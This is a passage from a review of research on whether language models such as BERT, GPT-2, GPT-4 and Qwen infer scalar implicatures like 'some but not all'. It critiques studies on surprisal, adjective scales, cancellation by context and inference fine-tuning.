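The measure over meanings worked in three of the four sets. The exception is the set with the fewest scales, the fewest participants and only ten answers per sentence. With 39 scales, a 95% confidence interval around −0.17 runs from about −0.46 to 0.16, so its result is compatible with those of the other three. The four sets are not fully independent, though, because they share many scales.

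Exact words may have worked better for "some" because few other words can replace "all". Those sentences had only eight candidates, including "most", "many" and "half". Even there, the measure over meanings had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.43. It also helped predict the ratings in a regression that included Degen's cues, whereas the exact word added nothing. The partitive and the other cues kept their own effects, so BERT's expectations do not explain why those cues matter.

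These correlations are modest, since a correlation of −0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation between scales. Some of the match with people may also come from the weights, which GloVe supplies. Giving every candidate the same weight would show how much the similarity between meanings contributes, and how much comes from GPT-2 expecting a common adjective more after some words than after others.

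Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-2's expectations resemble people's. Ronai and Xiang had asked people to complete short dialogues containing the weaker word and counted how often they produced the stronger one. GPT-2's surprisal correlated with those counts at −0.36. This result is compatible with the failure of van Tiel's word-listing experiment, because replacing a word is a different task from contrasting it with another. "Tight" readily replaces "snug" because the two are close in meaning, which also makes it less useful to say that something is snug but not tight.

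### The step that GPT-2 did not take

Hu and colleagues divide the inference into two steps. The hearer first works out which alternatives the speaker might have used and then rules them out. Their results bear mainly on the first step, because the words "but not" already exclude the alternative. GPT-2 could predict "huge" well after "big, but not" without taking "big" on its own to imply "not huge".

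The Rational Speech Act framework, which they discuss, describes the second step mathematically. In this framework, a hearer works backwards from what a speaker would say in each possible situation. One recent version also allows for uncertainty about the set of alternatives, A, that the speaker had in mind:

L(m | u) = Σ_A P(A) · [ S(u | m, A) P(m) / Σ_m′ S(u | m′, A) P(m′) ].

L(m | u) is the probability the hearer assigns to meaning m after hearing u, P(m) is its probability beforehand, and S is the probability that the speaker would choose u to convey m.

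Suppose a speaker calls an elephant "big", and the hearer had thought it equally likely to be merely big or enormous. If the speaker considered only the word "big", the probability that the elephant is not enormous stays at 50%. If the speaker also considered "enormous", and would call a merely big elephant "big" every time but an enormous one "big" only one time in three, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. A hearer who is 90% sure that the speaker considered "enormous" puts the probability at 72.5%, and one who is only 10% sure puts it at 52.5%.

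GPT-2's predictions could be used to estimate P(A). The researcher supplies everything else, including the speaker's preferences and the reasoning from what was said to what was not. Pre-training has therefore given GPT-2 one part of what is needed to derive the implicature, but the experiment does not test whether GPT-2 ever combines that part with the rest.

Even a complete account of alternatives would not explain all of the human data. Hu and colleagues borrow an example from Lassiter, "The movie started at 2:30". Most people would conclude that the movie did not also finish at 2:30, but they would infer this from knowing that movies take time, not from what else the speaker could have said.

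### Knowing that "awesome" is stronger than "good"

To rule out a stronger word, a model has to be able to rank words by strength. Lin and colleagues tested this ability separately from the implicature, using 185 adjective scales in three collections. Each scale covers one side of a quality, such as the range from "good" to "awesome".

They took vectors from two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. To test whether the vectors show which scale an adjective belongs to, they added the vectors for each scale's weakest and strongest words, then ranked the scales by the cosine similarity between this sum and the adjective's vector. An adjective scored 1 if its own scale came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The larger BERT averaged 0.85, 0.81 and nearly 1.00 on the three collections. Vectors that ignore context averaged 0.84, 0.72 and 0.98, so most of the success did not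 depend on context. The test is also easier for the words at either end of a scale, because their own vectors are part of the sum.

To compare adjectives by strength, they subtracted each scale's weakest word from its strongest and averaged the differences to get a general direction from weak to strong. They always took this direction from a different collection than the one they were testing. They counted an adjective as stronger if its vector pointed further in that direction. In the best results, 70%, 75% and 97% of pairs were in the right order. One successful method was to give the model a bare list such as "good great wonderful awesome" and average over different orders of the words. This may have worked because the contrast matters more when the words appear together.

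Lin and colleagues also tested the models' output, adding GPT-4, Falcon-7B-instruct and two sizes of Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. In one test, the models continued phrases such as "warm, if not", and passed if any of their five most likely words belonged to the same scale as the given word. GPT-4 passed in 54%, 27% and 50% of cases in the three collections. These scores are lower than those for vectors, but the vector test was a different task, ranking a fixed set of scales. In the other test, the models had to prefer phrases such as "good but not awesome" to "awesome but not good". GPT-4 got 67%, 74% and 85% of pairs right.

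The implicature test used 152 adjective pairs from three of the studies that Hu and colleagues had used. About 40 people had judged each pair. The correct answer was "yes" for the 37 pairs where at least half of them drew the implicature, and "no" for the rest. Lin and colleagues asked the models the same question and reported macro-F1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms for each answer separately and then averages the two results, so a model that always gave the more common answer, "no", would score only about 0.43.

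| System | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 |
| Regression on Hu and colleagues' two measures | 0.71 |
| Flan-T5, 3.5 billion parameters | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.82 |

GPT-4 was among the best at judging adjectives but did no better on implicature than a regression on the predictions of the much smaller GPT-2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because the regression had learned from labelled pairs in the other collections. The researchers also chose the best of three ways to turn probabilities into answers for Falcon and Flan-T5, but they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they could not correct for a general preference for "no".

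GPT-4 answered "no" for at least 90% of pairs, so it must have missed at least 22 of the 37 implicatures. When allowed to explain its answer about "likely" and "certain", it replied that "likely" does not explicitly rule out certainty, which is true on the literal reading. GPT-4 seems to have treated "conclude" as requiring proof, while the people in the experiment considered what the speaker probably meant. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it lacked knowledge of the implicatures. GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026 standards.

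Lin and colleagues argue that a hearer must know what the adjectives mean and also consider politeness, the surrounding conversation and whether the speaker might cancel the implicature. The test supports a gap between the two abilities in GPT-4, but dividing the pairs at 50% hides much of the diversity that the test is meant to measure. A pair on which 49% of people draw the implicature is grouped with one at 4% rather than one at 51%.

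### Sixty scales and two ways of asking

Cho's May 2026 study, *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, takes these differences into account across 60 scales. Cho tested three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, with the Qwen2 models ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Besides comparing probabilities directly, Cho used two kinds of prompt, with three wordings of each. In the yes/no prompts, the model is given "The movie is good" and asked separately about the conclusions "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The result counts as pragmatic if "Yes" is more probable for the first conclusion than for the second. In the two-choice prompts, the model is given both conclusions together and chooses one.

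Larger Flan-T5 models usually gave the pragmatic reading more often when prompted, but size had no consistent effect for Qwen2. Qwen2 rarely favoured the pragmatic reading in the direct measure but chose it almost every time in some two-choice prompts.

To see whether the models treated scales differently, Cho ranked the scales from most to least likely to produce the pragmatic reading and measured how steeply a model's share of pragmatic readings fell along the ranking. A slope of zero means the model treated all the scales alike.

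| Model | Direct | Yes/no prompts | Two-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0 to −1.91 |

Cho concludes that neither way of measuring is consistently better, and that differences between scales appear only in certain combinations of model and task. The zeros for Qwen2 are consistent with it always choosing option 1, which was always the pragmatic sentence. Swapping the options would show whether it was. The yes/no prompts avoid this problem, and Qwen2 did distinguish between scales on those.

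It is less clear whether the model distinguished between the scales as people do, because Cho does not specify whether the order of the scales came from human judgements or from each model's own results. The slopes suggest that it came from the models' results. If they are in percentage points per scale, the steepest possible slope for 60 scales is −2.5, which requires a model to choose the pragmatic reading every time for the first 30 and never for the last 30. Flan-T5 Large came close, at −2.37. If the order came from human judgements, that slope would mean the model agreed almost perfectly with people about which scales belong in which half, far more than any model did in the other studies. A steep slope under the model's own order shows only that it treats some scales differently from others. Cho's steering experiment left a similar doubt, because the human order determined how far each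 scale moved.

A simple correlation across scales between each model's share of pragmatic readings and people's implicature rates would remove the doubt. Every model in Cho's study had been trained to follow instructions, so running the yes/no prompts on Qwen2's base models as well would help show how much of any agreement came from pre-training.

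## Do the models adjust the implicature to the conversation?

Language models adjust the implicature to the conversation in some tests, but less reliably than people do. This matters because a model may have learned only to attach "not all" to the word "some". Such a model would do well on many of the tests so far, which present a single sentence without context, but it would make mistakes in a conversation. The inference should be strong when someone has just asked whether all the students passed, weak when the speaker has seen only half the results, and absent if the speaker adds that they all did pass.

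Some words carry a suggestion that no context removes. "But", for example, suggests a contrast wherever it appears. A model that always associated "some" with "not all" would in effect treat "not all" the same way, as part of what "some" means. A conversational implicature, however, can change completely with new information about what the speaker believes, as Ruis and colleagues note, citing the linguist Christopher Potts.

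### The question under discussion

Whether a hearer infers "not all" depends partly on the question under discussion, meaning the question the speakers are trying to settle. If the reply to "Did all students pass?" is "Some students passed", the hearer will conclude that not all did, since otherwise the speaker could have said yes. If the question was "Did any students pass?", the same reply answers it completely, and the hearer has no particular reason to think about "all".

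People respond to this difference. In a 2018 study by Yang and colleagues, participants read replies such as "I folded some sweaters" after a question about "all" or "any" sweaters. When the question used "all", they rated the replies lower and measures of their mental effort were higher. A model that adjusts the implicature should also treat the two dialogues differently, although a difference could have other causes.

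### Ten earlier turns that did not help

The people who rated Degen's telephone sentences saw up to ten preceding utterances, but the network that Schuster and colleagues trained to predict the ratings received only the sentence. Versions that also received the earlier utterances predicted the ratings no better, and sometimes worse. Cutting the context to the last two or five utterances, which should have removed some irrelevant talk, did not help either.

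This could be because the sentence alone contains everything that matters, or because the network failed to use helpful information in the earlier utterances. To find out which, Schuster and colleagues had 680 new people rate the sentences without context, with ten ratings per sentence. The new averages correlated with the original ones at 0.68 and clustered nearer the middle of the scale. The original ratings had tended to fall into a high group and a low group, so many of the new raters were probably unsure what the speaker meant.

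Two groups of ten would not agree perfectly even if they saw exactly the same text, but the correlation of 0.93 from resampling the original ratings suggests that they should agree better than this. Let s be the real variance between sentences and e the extra variance that comes from asking only ten people. The resampled averages contain this error twice and the original averages contain it once, so

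0.93² ≈ (s + e) / (s + 2e),

which makes s about 5.4 times as large as e. Two separate groups of ten would then have a correlation of s / (s + e), or about 0.84. The fall from there to 0.68 is a rough measure of what people lost without the conversation.

The earlier utterances therefore contained useful information, and the network had room to improve on its 0.78. Oddly, the network matched the original ratings better than people did when neither saw the context. It had trained on ratings from people who knew the conversation, so it could learn what sort of conversation a sentence usually comes from. It predicted the new ratings, from people who saw no context, less well, scoring 0.66.

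The failure may lie in how the network combined the texts rather than in BERT. Schuster and colleagues gave BERT the target sentence first and the earlier utterances second, the reverse of their order in the call. They then discarded BERT's vectors for the earlier utterances, so the conversation could affect the prediction only by changing the target sentence's vectors. The network also had only 954 training sentences to learn which parts of ten rambling turns mattered. Schuster and colleagues concluded that their representation of the conversation was inadequate, and suggested borrowing methods from systems that answer questions about long texts.

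### "All" and "any" in BERT and GPT-2

In the second experiment of *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim presented each of their 198 sentences as a reply and varied the question before it. For example, "Some information should be secret" followed either "Should all information be secret?" or "Should any information be secret?" They measured surprisal, assuming that the reply would be harder for a model to process when it called for an implicature.

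BERT's median surprisal did not differ significantly between "all" (0.00045 bits) and "any" (0.00041 bits; p = 0.48). GPT-2's was slightly but significantly higher after "all" (6.33 bits) than after "any" (6.09 bits; p < 0.01). Cho and Kim concluded that BERT encodes "not all" in "some" by default, as in Levinson's account, while GPT-2 infers it from context, as in Sperber and Wilson's.

The result for BERT has a simpler explanation, which is that its scores were already close to the maximum. They came from next-sentence prediction, a pre-training task in which BERT was trained to predict whether one passage really followed another. Converted back into probabilities, both medians are about 99.97%. BERT rated the reply as almost certain to follow the question in either case, perhaps because the reply and the question share most of their words. This left hardly any room for the question to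 change the score, so the question might affect BERT in ways this measure could not detect.

The default account doesn't predict the absence of a difference either. If hearers infer "not all" automatically and it takes effort to withdraw that inference after the "any" question, that question should be the harder one. Cho and Kim also suggest that the inference may not need context, citing Schuster and colleagues, who did not improve their predictions by adding it. But the ratings that people gave without context count against this.

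For GPT-2, Cho and Kim joined the question and the reply into one text and measured the probability of the next word rather than the reply itself. Almost any change in the question could cause a small change in that probability. Even if the score did reflect the reply, "some" might be less surprising after "any" just because people often use the two words together in questions and answers. The difference between 6.33 and 6.09 bits is also small, equivalent to probabilities of about 1.2% and 1.5%.

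A control could separate word association from implicature. For any reply r, let

D(r) = surprisal of r after the "all" question − surprisal of r after the "any" question.

"Only some information should be secret" explicitly says "not all", so the hearer doesn't have to infer it. If the extra surprisal comes from drawing the implicature, D should be larger for "some" than for "only some". If it comes from how well the word "some" goes with "all" or "any", D should be about the same for both. Even a clear difference would not show which reading GPT-2 had computed. Surprisal can predict how much effort people need to process a word, but GPT-2 does the same amount of computation for expected and unexpected words.

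In a more recent study, *Expectations in implicatures*, Ginige Batlle and Rohde (2026) gave short dialogues to 35 people and, in 59 separate runs, to ChatGPT 5.2, and asked directly about their interpretations. In one dialogue, Manu says of Toby's house, "It's small," after Jeanne asks either whether the house is tiny or whether Manu has been there. Participants judged whether Manu could be conveying that the house is tiny, and a "no" counted as drawing the implicature that it is not. Other dialogues tested manner implicatures, which arise when a speaker says something in an oddly roundabout way. For example, one speaker says that somebody seems to have gone at John's head with "electric-powered cutting implements", which suggests that the haircut is bad.

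The preceding question affected both people and ChatGPT overall. Its effect on people was similar for the two kinds of implicature, but ChatGPT's answers changed more for manner implicatures than for words like "small". Ginige Batlle and Rohde take this as a sign that ChatGPT relies on surface cues where a word supplies one, much as a default account would predict. This fits a fixed association better than Cho and Kim's result for BERT does, because the measure did change for manner implicatures. Still, "It's small" after "Toby's house is tiny, right?" can also sound like mild agreement, so a "yes" there need not mean that a reader has ignored the question. The 59 runs also all came from one model, so they show how consistent that model is but not whether others behave the same way.

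### When the speaker takes it back

Cancellation is a harder test for a fixed association, because the right answer reverses when the implicature is cancelled. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) built a set of 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that weakens or negates it. Forty-six come from Degen's telephone sentences with "some". In one of these, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do, and the added remark is "I think they all do that now." The rest come from newspaper articles (31), short invented exchanges (144) and real telephone conversations (50). Professional linguists checked the items and replaced or removed those where the implicature was implausible or the remark did not cancel it.

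The models answered whether an interpretation, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", was true or false. Let b be the interpretation, u the original utterance and c the cancelling remark. A model recognises an implicature if

P(b | u) > P(not b | u),

and recognises the cancellation if

P(b | u, c) < P(b | u).

A successful belief update requires both. The study covered 28 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 families, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the open models. For the GPT models, they collected ten answers per question and used the share that were "true".

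Ninety people used a seven-point scale to rate how likely each interpretation was, with five people rating each item. Each person saw half of their items with the cancelling remark and half without. An implicature counted as recognised if its rating was above the raters' own average, and as cancelled if the rating fell when the remark was present.

The results for the 46 items with "some" include two controls. In one, the model judged the interpretation without seeing the utterance. In the other, the follow-up remark supported "not all", for example by mentioning that some places are exempt.

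| | Accepted "not all" | Accepted it without the utterance | Probability fell after cancellation | Probability rose after support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 96% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 98% | 91% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96% | 93% | 98% | 48% |
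| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 93% | 87% | 15% |

Of the 28 versions, 17 accepted at least 89% of the "not all" interpretations with the utterance, and 25 did without it. GPT-5.2 accepted them less often with the utterance (80%) than without it (98%). Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised "not all" as the reading of "some". The models could also be using general knowledge, since few practices are true of all places or of none, so "some, but not all" is usually a safe guess. Either way, accepting the interpretation is poor evidence that a model inferred it from what the speaker said.

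The perfect human score should also be interpreted cautiously, since Degen's raters often did not infer "not all" in these telephone calls. Here the linguists had replaced implausible items. People's ratings also only had to exceed their own average, and the many items with a cancelling remark lowered that average, making it easier for the other items to pass. The models had to pass a fixed threshold of 50%.

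Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 4B come closest to a fixed association. Both accepted every "not all" interpretation, and their confidence fell in only about a third of cases after a remark such as "I think they all do that now". But when the speaker contradicted the implicature outright, with something like "actually, all of them do", confidence fell in 80% of cases for Gemma and 87% for Qwen.

The larger models usually lowered the probability after a cancelling remark, but the measure counts any decrease, even one from 0.95 to 0.94. The control with supporting remarks suggests that some of these decreases had little to do with cancellation. Qwen 2.5 32B lowered the probability of "not all" in 40 of 46 cases after a cancelling remark, but raised it in only 6 of 46 after a supporting one. Some of the other 40 may be ties, or cases where the probability was already too high to rise noticeably. But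 it is quite possible that almost any extra sentence lowered this model's probability slightly. Qwen 3 32B gives better evidence of sensitivity to the remarks, because the probability fell in 45 cases after a cancelling remark and rose in 22 after a supporting one. Reporting the average size of the changes would have made these comparisons much easier.

Even a large decrease would not prove that the model had derived an implicature. "They all do that now" contradicts "not all", so the decrease should also occur if the model's "not all" prediction came only from general knowledge.

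The gap between people and models was wider in the real telephone conversations than in the invented exchanges, where people scored 90% and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 79%. In the telephone conversations, the implicatures mostly depend on the situation instead of a particular word. In one, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near home, until one of them adds that the house is taking up their time. People succeeded on both parts of the test in 72% of these items, compared with 40% for Qwen 3 32B and 28% for GPT-5.4. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of any model, 54%, but it accepted 92% of the implicatures without seeing the conversation, so a tendency to answer "true" probably raised its score.

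The scores for the GPT models may be too low. If a model's probability of answering "true" falls from 99% to 95%, ten sampled answers will often all be "true" both times, and the item then counts as a failure. An open model with the same probabilities would pass. This could explain part of GPT-5.4's low cancellation score on the telephone conversations (38%, against 78% for Qwen 3 32B).

The measured rate of cancellation for "some" may also depend on how cancellations are counted. Kou and colleagues reran the test on Qwen 3 8B and found that it recognised 46% of the cancellations, compared with 83% in the original study, though extended reasoning changed the result considerably. They generally count the answers a model writes, which change only if the probability moves a long way, and this might account for the gap. If so, Qwen 3 8B usually gave "not all" a lower probability after the speaker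 took it back, but the drop was often too small to change its answer.

Evidence from Korean supports this. The markers *nun* and *lul* attach to nouns and can suggest that a statement applies only to what the noun names. Speakers can cancel this suggestion when it comes from *lul*, but not when it comes from *nun*. In *Do language models capture implied discourse meanings?* (2024), ChatGPT and 34 people rated how appropriate various continuations were. ChatGPT's ratings roughly matched people's for *nun*, but it rated continuations that contradicted the implicature of *lul* lower than people did. It seems to have treated the cancellable implicature more like one that can't be cancelled.

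### What the speaker knows

The implicature also requires a speaker who knows the full results, unlike the teacher who has marked only half the papers. Suppose a hearer at first thinks it equally likely that all the students passed and that some did not. A teacher who knows all the results would say "some" only in the second case, so a hearer who hears "some" can conclude that not all passed. A teacher who has seen half the results would say "some" in both cases, so the hearer should stay at 50%. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller that supported this prediction. People drew the implicature less when the speaker knew less.

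This test is particularly good at detecting a fixed association, because the sentence with "some" can stay the same and the context never has to mention "all" or "not all". The cancelling remarks in the July study usually revealed the answer by stating that all of them do. Here the model has to infer why incomplete knowledge matters.

Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which a speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of trained annotators judged 24 of these. As intended, they found "some" misleading in all 12 scenarios where the speaker had checked everything and acceptable in all 12 where the speaker had not.

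Most models' answers depended little on whether the speaker had full knowledge. With extended reasoning, Qwen 3 32B gave the pragmatic answer only 4.2 percentage points more often when the speaker did. The same model lowered its confidence in "not all" after 45 of 46 cancelling remarks, so a model can apparently react to a contradiction without understanding why speakers choose "some". The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which showed a gap of 84 points at its low reasoning setting. A fixed link between "some" and "not all" could not produce a gap that large. But it is unclear whether gpt-oss-120b learned this from predicting text or from post-training, because the same scenarios were not run on a base model.

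## Does training on general inference bring out implicatures?

Training BERT on general inference brought out the implicature from "some", though inconsistently, but not the implicatures from the other scales in the same test. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT model on a big collection of everyday inferences that seems to contain very few implicatures, then tested it on implicatures.

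In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The MultiNLI collection has about 392,000 training pairs, labeled by people who had no training in logic and went by common sense. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) point out in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* that MultiNLI counts "people formed a line" as following from "people began to form a line", although something might have stopped them. By that standard, "not all students passed" could well follow from "some students passed".

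This experiment fine-tunes BERT, but on labels that are not about "some", so it lies between the experiments on frozen vectors and those that train on the implicature itself.

### Two acceptable answers for each pair

Jeretič and colleagues wrote sentence templates and used a program to fill them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The templates covered six kinds of scale: some/all, or/and, can/have to, numbers such as two/three, adjectives such as good/excellent, and verbs such as run/sprint. Each kind has 100 sets of twelve sentence pairs. One pair has the premise "Some skateboards tipped over" and the hypothesis "Not all skateboards tipped over". Generated sentences can be strange ("Ten bananas were scorching"), but the researchers know exactly how the two sentences in a pair differ.

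Since people can reasonably take either reading, each pair has a literal label and a pragmatic one. These are the six target pairs for some/all:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
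| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

In the fourth row, the sentence with "all" literally entails the one with "some", because if all the skateboards tipped over, then some did. But the two sentences conflict for someone who takes "some" to mean "some but not all". The other six pairs in each set are controls. For example, "all" and "none" contradict each other on both readings.

### How BERT labelled "some"

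BERT got essentially all the controls right. On the some/all targets, 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic label, 36% matched the literal one and 9% matched neither.

The controls are easier than they look, because the right answer to all of them is "contradiction". A model that always gave that answer would pass every control and match the pragmatic label on four of the six targets. It would match neither label on the other two, which is a third of its target answers. BERT's rate was far lower, at 9%, so it was not just answering "contradiction".

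BERT gave pragmatic answers more often when the word that triggers the implicature was in the premise. For example, it was more likely to label a pair contradictory when "some" came first and "all" second than when the order was reversed. It also gave fewer pragmatic answers to pairs with a negation. Lin and colleagues' summary that BERT nearly always inferred "not all" from "some" can therefore be true only of some pairs.

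Jeretič and colleagues do not report human answers to the same pairs, so it is hard to tell whether 55% is high or low. BERT's rate of literal answers, 36%, is within the range that Dupuy and colleagues give for adults, although the tasks differ.

A fixed association could also produce the pragmatic answers. A model that treats "some" and "not all" as synonyms for "some but not all" would have only three possibilities to distinguish (all, none, and something in between). It would give the pragmatic label on every row of the table and pass every control. Because no context cancels the implicature, the test cannot distinguish such a model from one that infers the implicature. BERT's sensitivity to order is some evidence against a completely fixed association, because synonyms should work the same way in both directions.

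On the or/and, adjective and verb scales, BERT treated the two words as synonyms. It labelled "good" as entailing "excellent" as well as the reverse, which is wrong on either reading. Its answers for can/have to were split among all three labels, and its answers for numbers fitted no consistent interpretation. These results show that BERT failed to rank the words by strength, a step that comes before the implicature. They also illustrate Cho's warning about testing some/all alone, since BERT would have looked much better on that scale than on all six.

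The study also tested presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted. BERT reliably recognised some of them, such as that Jo has a cat in "Jo's cat yawned", but it almost never recognised those involving an exact number.

### Did the knowledge come from pre-training?

Jeretič and colleagues think that training on general inference probably did bring out implicatures in BERT. In their view, BERT picked up pragmatic information from ordinary text, because writers assume that readers can draw pragmatic inferences. BERT then learned from MultiNLI to treat commonsense inferences as entailments, and extended this to the inference from "some" to "not all".

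Jeretič and colleagues' main evidence is that MultiNLI contains few implicatures. Three experts in semantics and pragmatics went through 200 randomly chosen pairs. At least two of them agreed on only three implicatures, all of which were loose inferences from knowledge of the world and none of which involved "some" and "all". The experts often disagreed, and at least one marked an implicature in 42 pairs, but Jeretič and colleagues judged that a model could reliably learn from only 19 of these. Again, most did not depend on a particular word.

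However, finding no some/all implicatures in a sample of only 200 pairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to about 1.5%. In a collection of 392,000 pairs, that would be nearly 6,000 examples, and Schuster and colleagues' network learned a good deal about "some" from 954 sentences. The real number may be much lower, but the check can't rule out that the collection contains enough examples to teach the inference directly.

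BERT might also have learned from training pairs that don't involve implicature. People who write contradictions for a dataset like this often use words such as "not", and researchers have found that models rely on this pattern. If writers often turned "some" into "all" to produce a false hypothesis, BERT could have learned that the two conflict without connecting this to what speakers mean. That would fit its tendency to give the pragmatic answer more often for "some" followed by "all" than for "some" followed by "not all", where the pragmatic answer is "entailment". Jeretič and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that seeing both words of the scale makes the implicature easier to draw.

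Two simpler models, also trained on MultiNLI, give a partial check on whether inference training alone explains BERT's results. One adds up the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence, and the other, InferSent, feeds GloVe vectors to an LSTM. Neither reliably passed the controls, so inference training does not produce BERT's results in every model. But the two models differ from BERT in design as well as in pre-training, and they were much worse at MultiNLI itself, with 49.6% and 67.6% correct against 86.6% for BERT.

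A cleaner comparison would give the same training to a copy of BERT with random weights. If the copy passed the controls but labelled "some" literally, pre-training would explain the difference. If it failed the controls, which is quite likely, we could conclude little about implicature. Another option is to probe BERT before fine-tuning, using few labelled examples and the controls that Hewitt and Liang recommend. A third is to remove every MultiNLI pair that contrasts "some" with "all", "not all" or "none", and train again. If BERT still gave pragmatic answers, it could not have learned them from those pairs. The 2020 study includes none of these tests, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

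### Adjectives and adverbs after inference training

The inference-trained BERT failed on adjectives, behaving as if it had no information about their relative strength, but pre-training may still have taught it some. Lin and colleagues could put most adjective pairs in order of strength using vectors from models that had no inference training.

*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) found the same gap with other tests of what gradable adjectives such as "tall" mean. On most of the tests, even models that did well on MultiNLI scored lower than they would have by always giving the most common answer. After further training on part of the test set, DeBERTa did well on adjectives and kinds of test that it had not trained on. Liu, Xiang and Ding suggest that DeBERTa may have learned about degrees in pre-training but needed specific examples to apply the knowledge. Jeretič and colleagues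 say something similar about "some", but here general inference training was not enough to bring out any such knowledge.

Lorge and Pierrehumbert tested adverbs such as "sometimes" and "always". Without fine-tuning, they estimated each adverb's effect by taking an adjective's vector after the adverb and subtracting the adjective's vector on its own. They then checked how far the difference pointed from the bottom of the scale towards the top. The larger BERT put 64% of pairs in the right order. It did well on likelihood, from "maybe" to "definitely", with a rank correlation of 0.88, and worse on degree, from "hardly" to "completely", with 0.39.

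Lorge and Pierrehumbert also tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The models had to accept that "It is always cold" entails "It is sometimes cold" and reject the reverse. BERT got 45% right and RoBERTa 43%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that training on loosely defined inferences does not help with strict ones.

The result doesn't show whether the models draw the implicature. A model that treats the two adverbs as synonyms would accept both directions and score 50%, but a model that reads "sometimes" as "not always" would reject both and get the same score. Reporting the two directions separately would show which error the models were making.

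### Implicatures that do not depend on a scale

Training on general inference has also transferred poorly to non-scalar implicatures. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, collected 34,268 indirect answers to yes/no questions, such as "I love Tuscan food" in reply to "Do you like Italian food?" They turned each question into a statement and used a BERT model trained on MultiNLI to predict whether the answer entailed it. The model was right 28.9% of the time, while always guessing "yes" would have scored 49.3%.

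Much of this failure may come from how they translated the labels. They counted "neutral" as "in the middle, neither yes nor no", which is correct for only about 3% of the answers. A model that labeled answers "neutral" because, for example, liking Tuscan food doesn't strictly guarantee liking Italian food would therefore be wrong nearly every time.

A fairer comparison is between models that also trained on the indirect answers. BERT scored 87.8% without MultiNLI and 88.2% after training on MultiNLI first, which was not a significant difference. With finer distinctions such as "probably yes", the scores were 84.0% and 84.8%, a small but significant gain. With nearly 20,000 training examples, BERT may have had little left to learn from general inference training, which might help more when there are only a few dozen examples.

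In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) repeated the transfer test with a larger model, T5-XXL, and a broader set of implications. In one item, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." The explicit hypothesis is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied one is that she would rather not go. The researchers fine-tuned T5-XXL separately on four general inference datasets and trained a classifier to estimate how many of the entailments in each dataset were implied.

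| Training data | Implied share of its entailments | Explicit entailments recognised | Implied entailments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 3.7% | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 98.3% | 71.4% |

Every item in the last column is a true entailment, so each score is the share of items the model accepted. Havaldar and colleagues describe 50% as random guessing, but a cautious model could also accept half the items without guessing. They suggest that ANLI worked best because it contains the most implied entailments. The other three datasets don't follow that pattern, since SNLI has more implied entailments than MultiNLI or WANLI but gave the lowest score. ANLI's general difficulty may also have helped, since people wrote its examples to fool models.

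After training on the new dataset itself, T5-XXL scored 88.5% on implied entailments, even though the task now required separating them from explicit ones. Six larger models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored between 61% and 74% with eight examples in the prompt. Some of their errors may have been implied entailments that they labelled as explicit. The benefit of training T5-XXL carried over only partly to new material. After training on conversations, it scored 69.5% on descriptions of social situations, compared with 91.3% for a model trained on such descriptions.

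### Training on some scales and testing on others

When researchers do include implicatures in the training data, newer models pass tests like the ones BERT failed. *ImplicaTR* (Halat and Atlamaz, 2024) presents a Turkish dataset of 19,350 pairs built from 44 scales, with "implicature" as a fourth label. After training on about 12,000 of the pairs, a DeBERTa model that had already been trained on general inference labelled 97% of new pairs correctly. Gemma and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, reached 98%.

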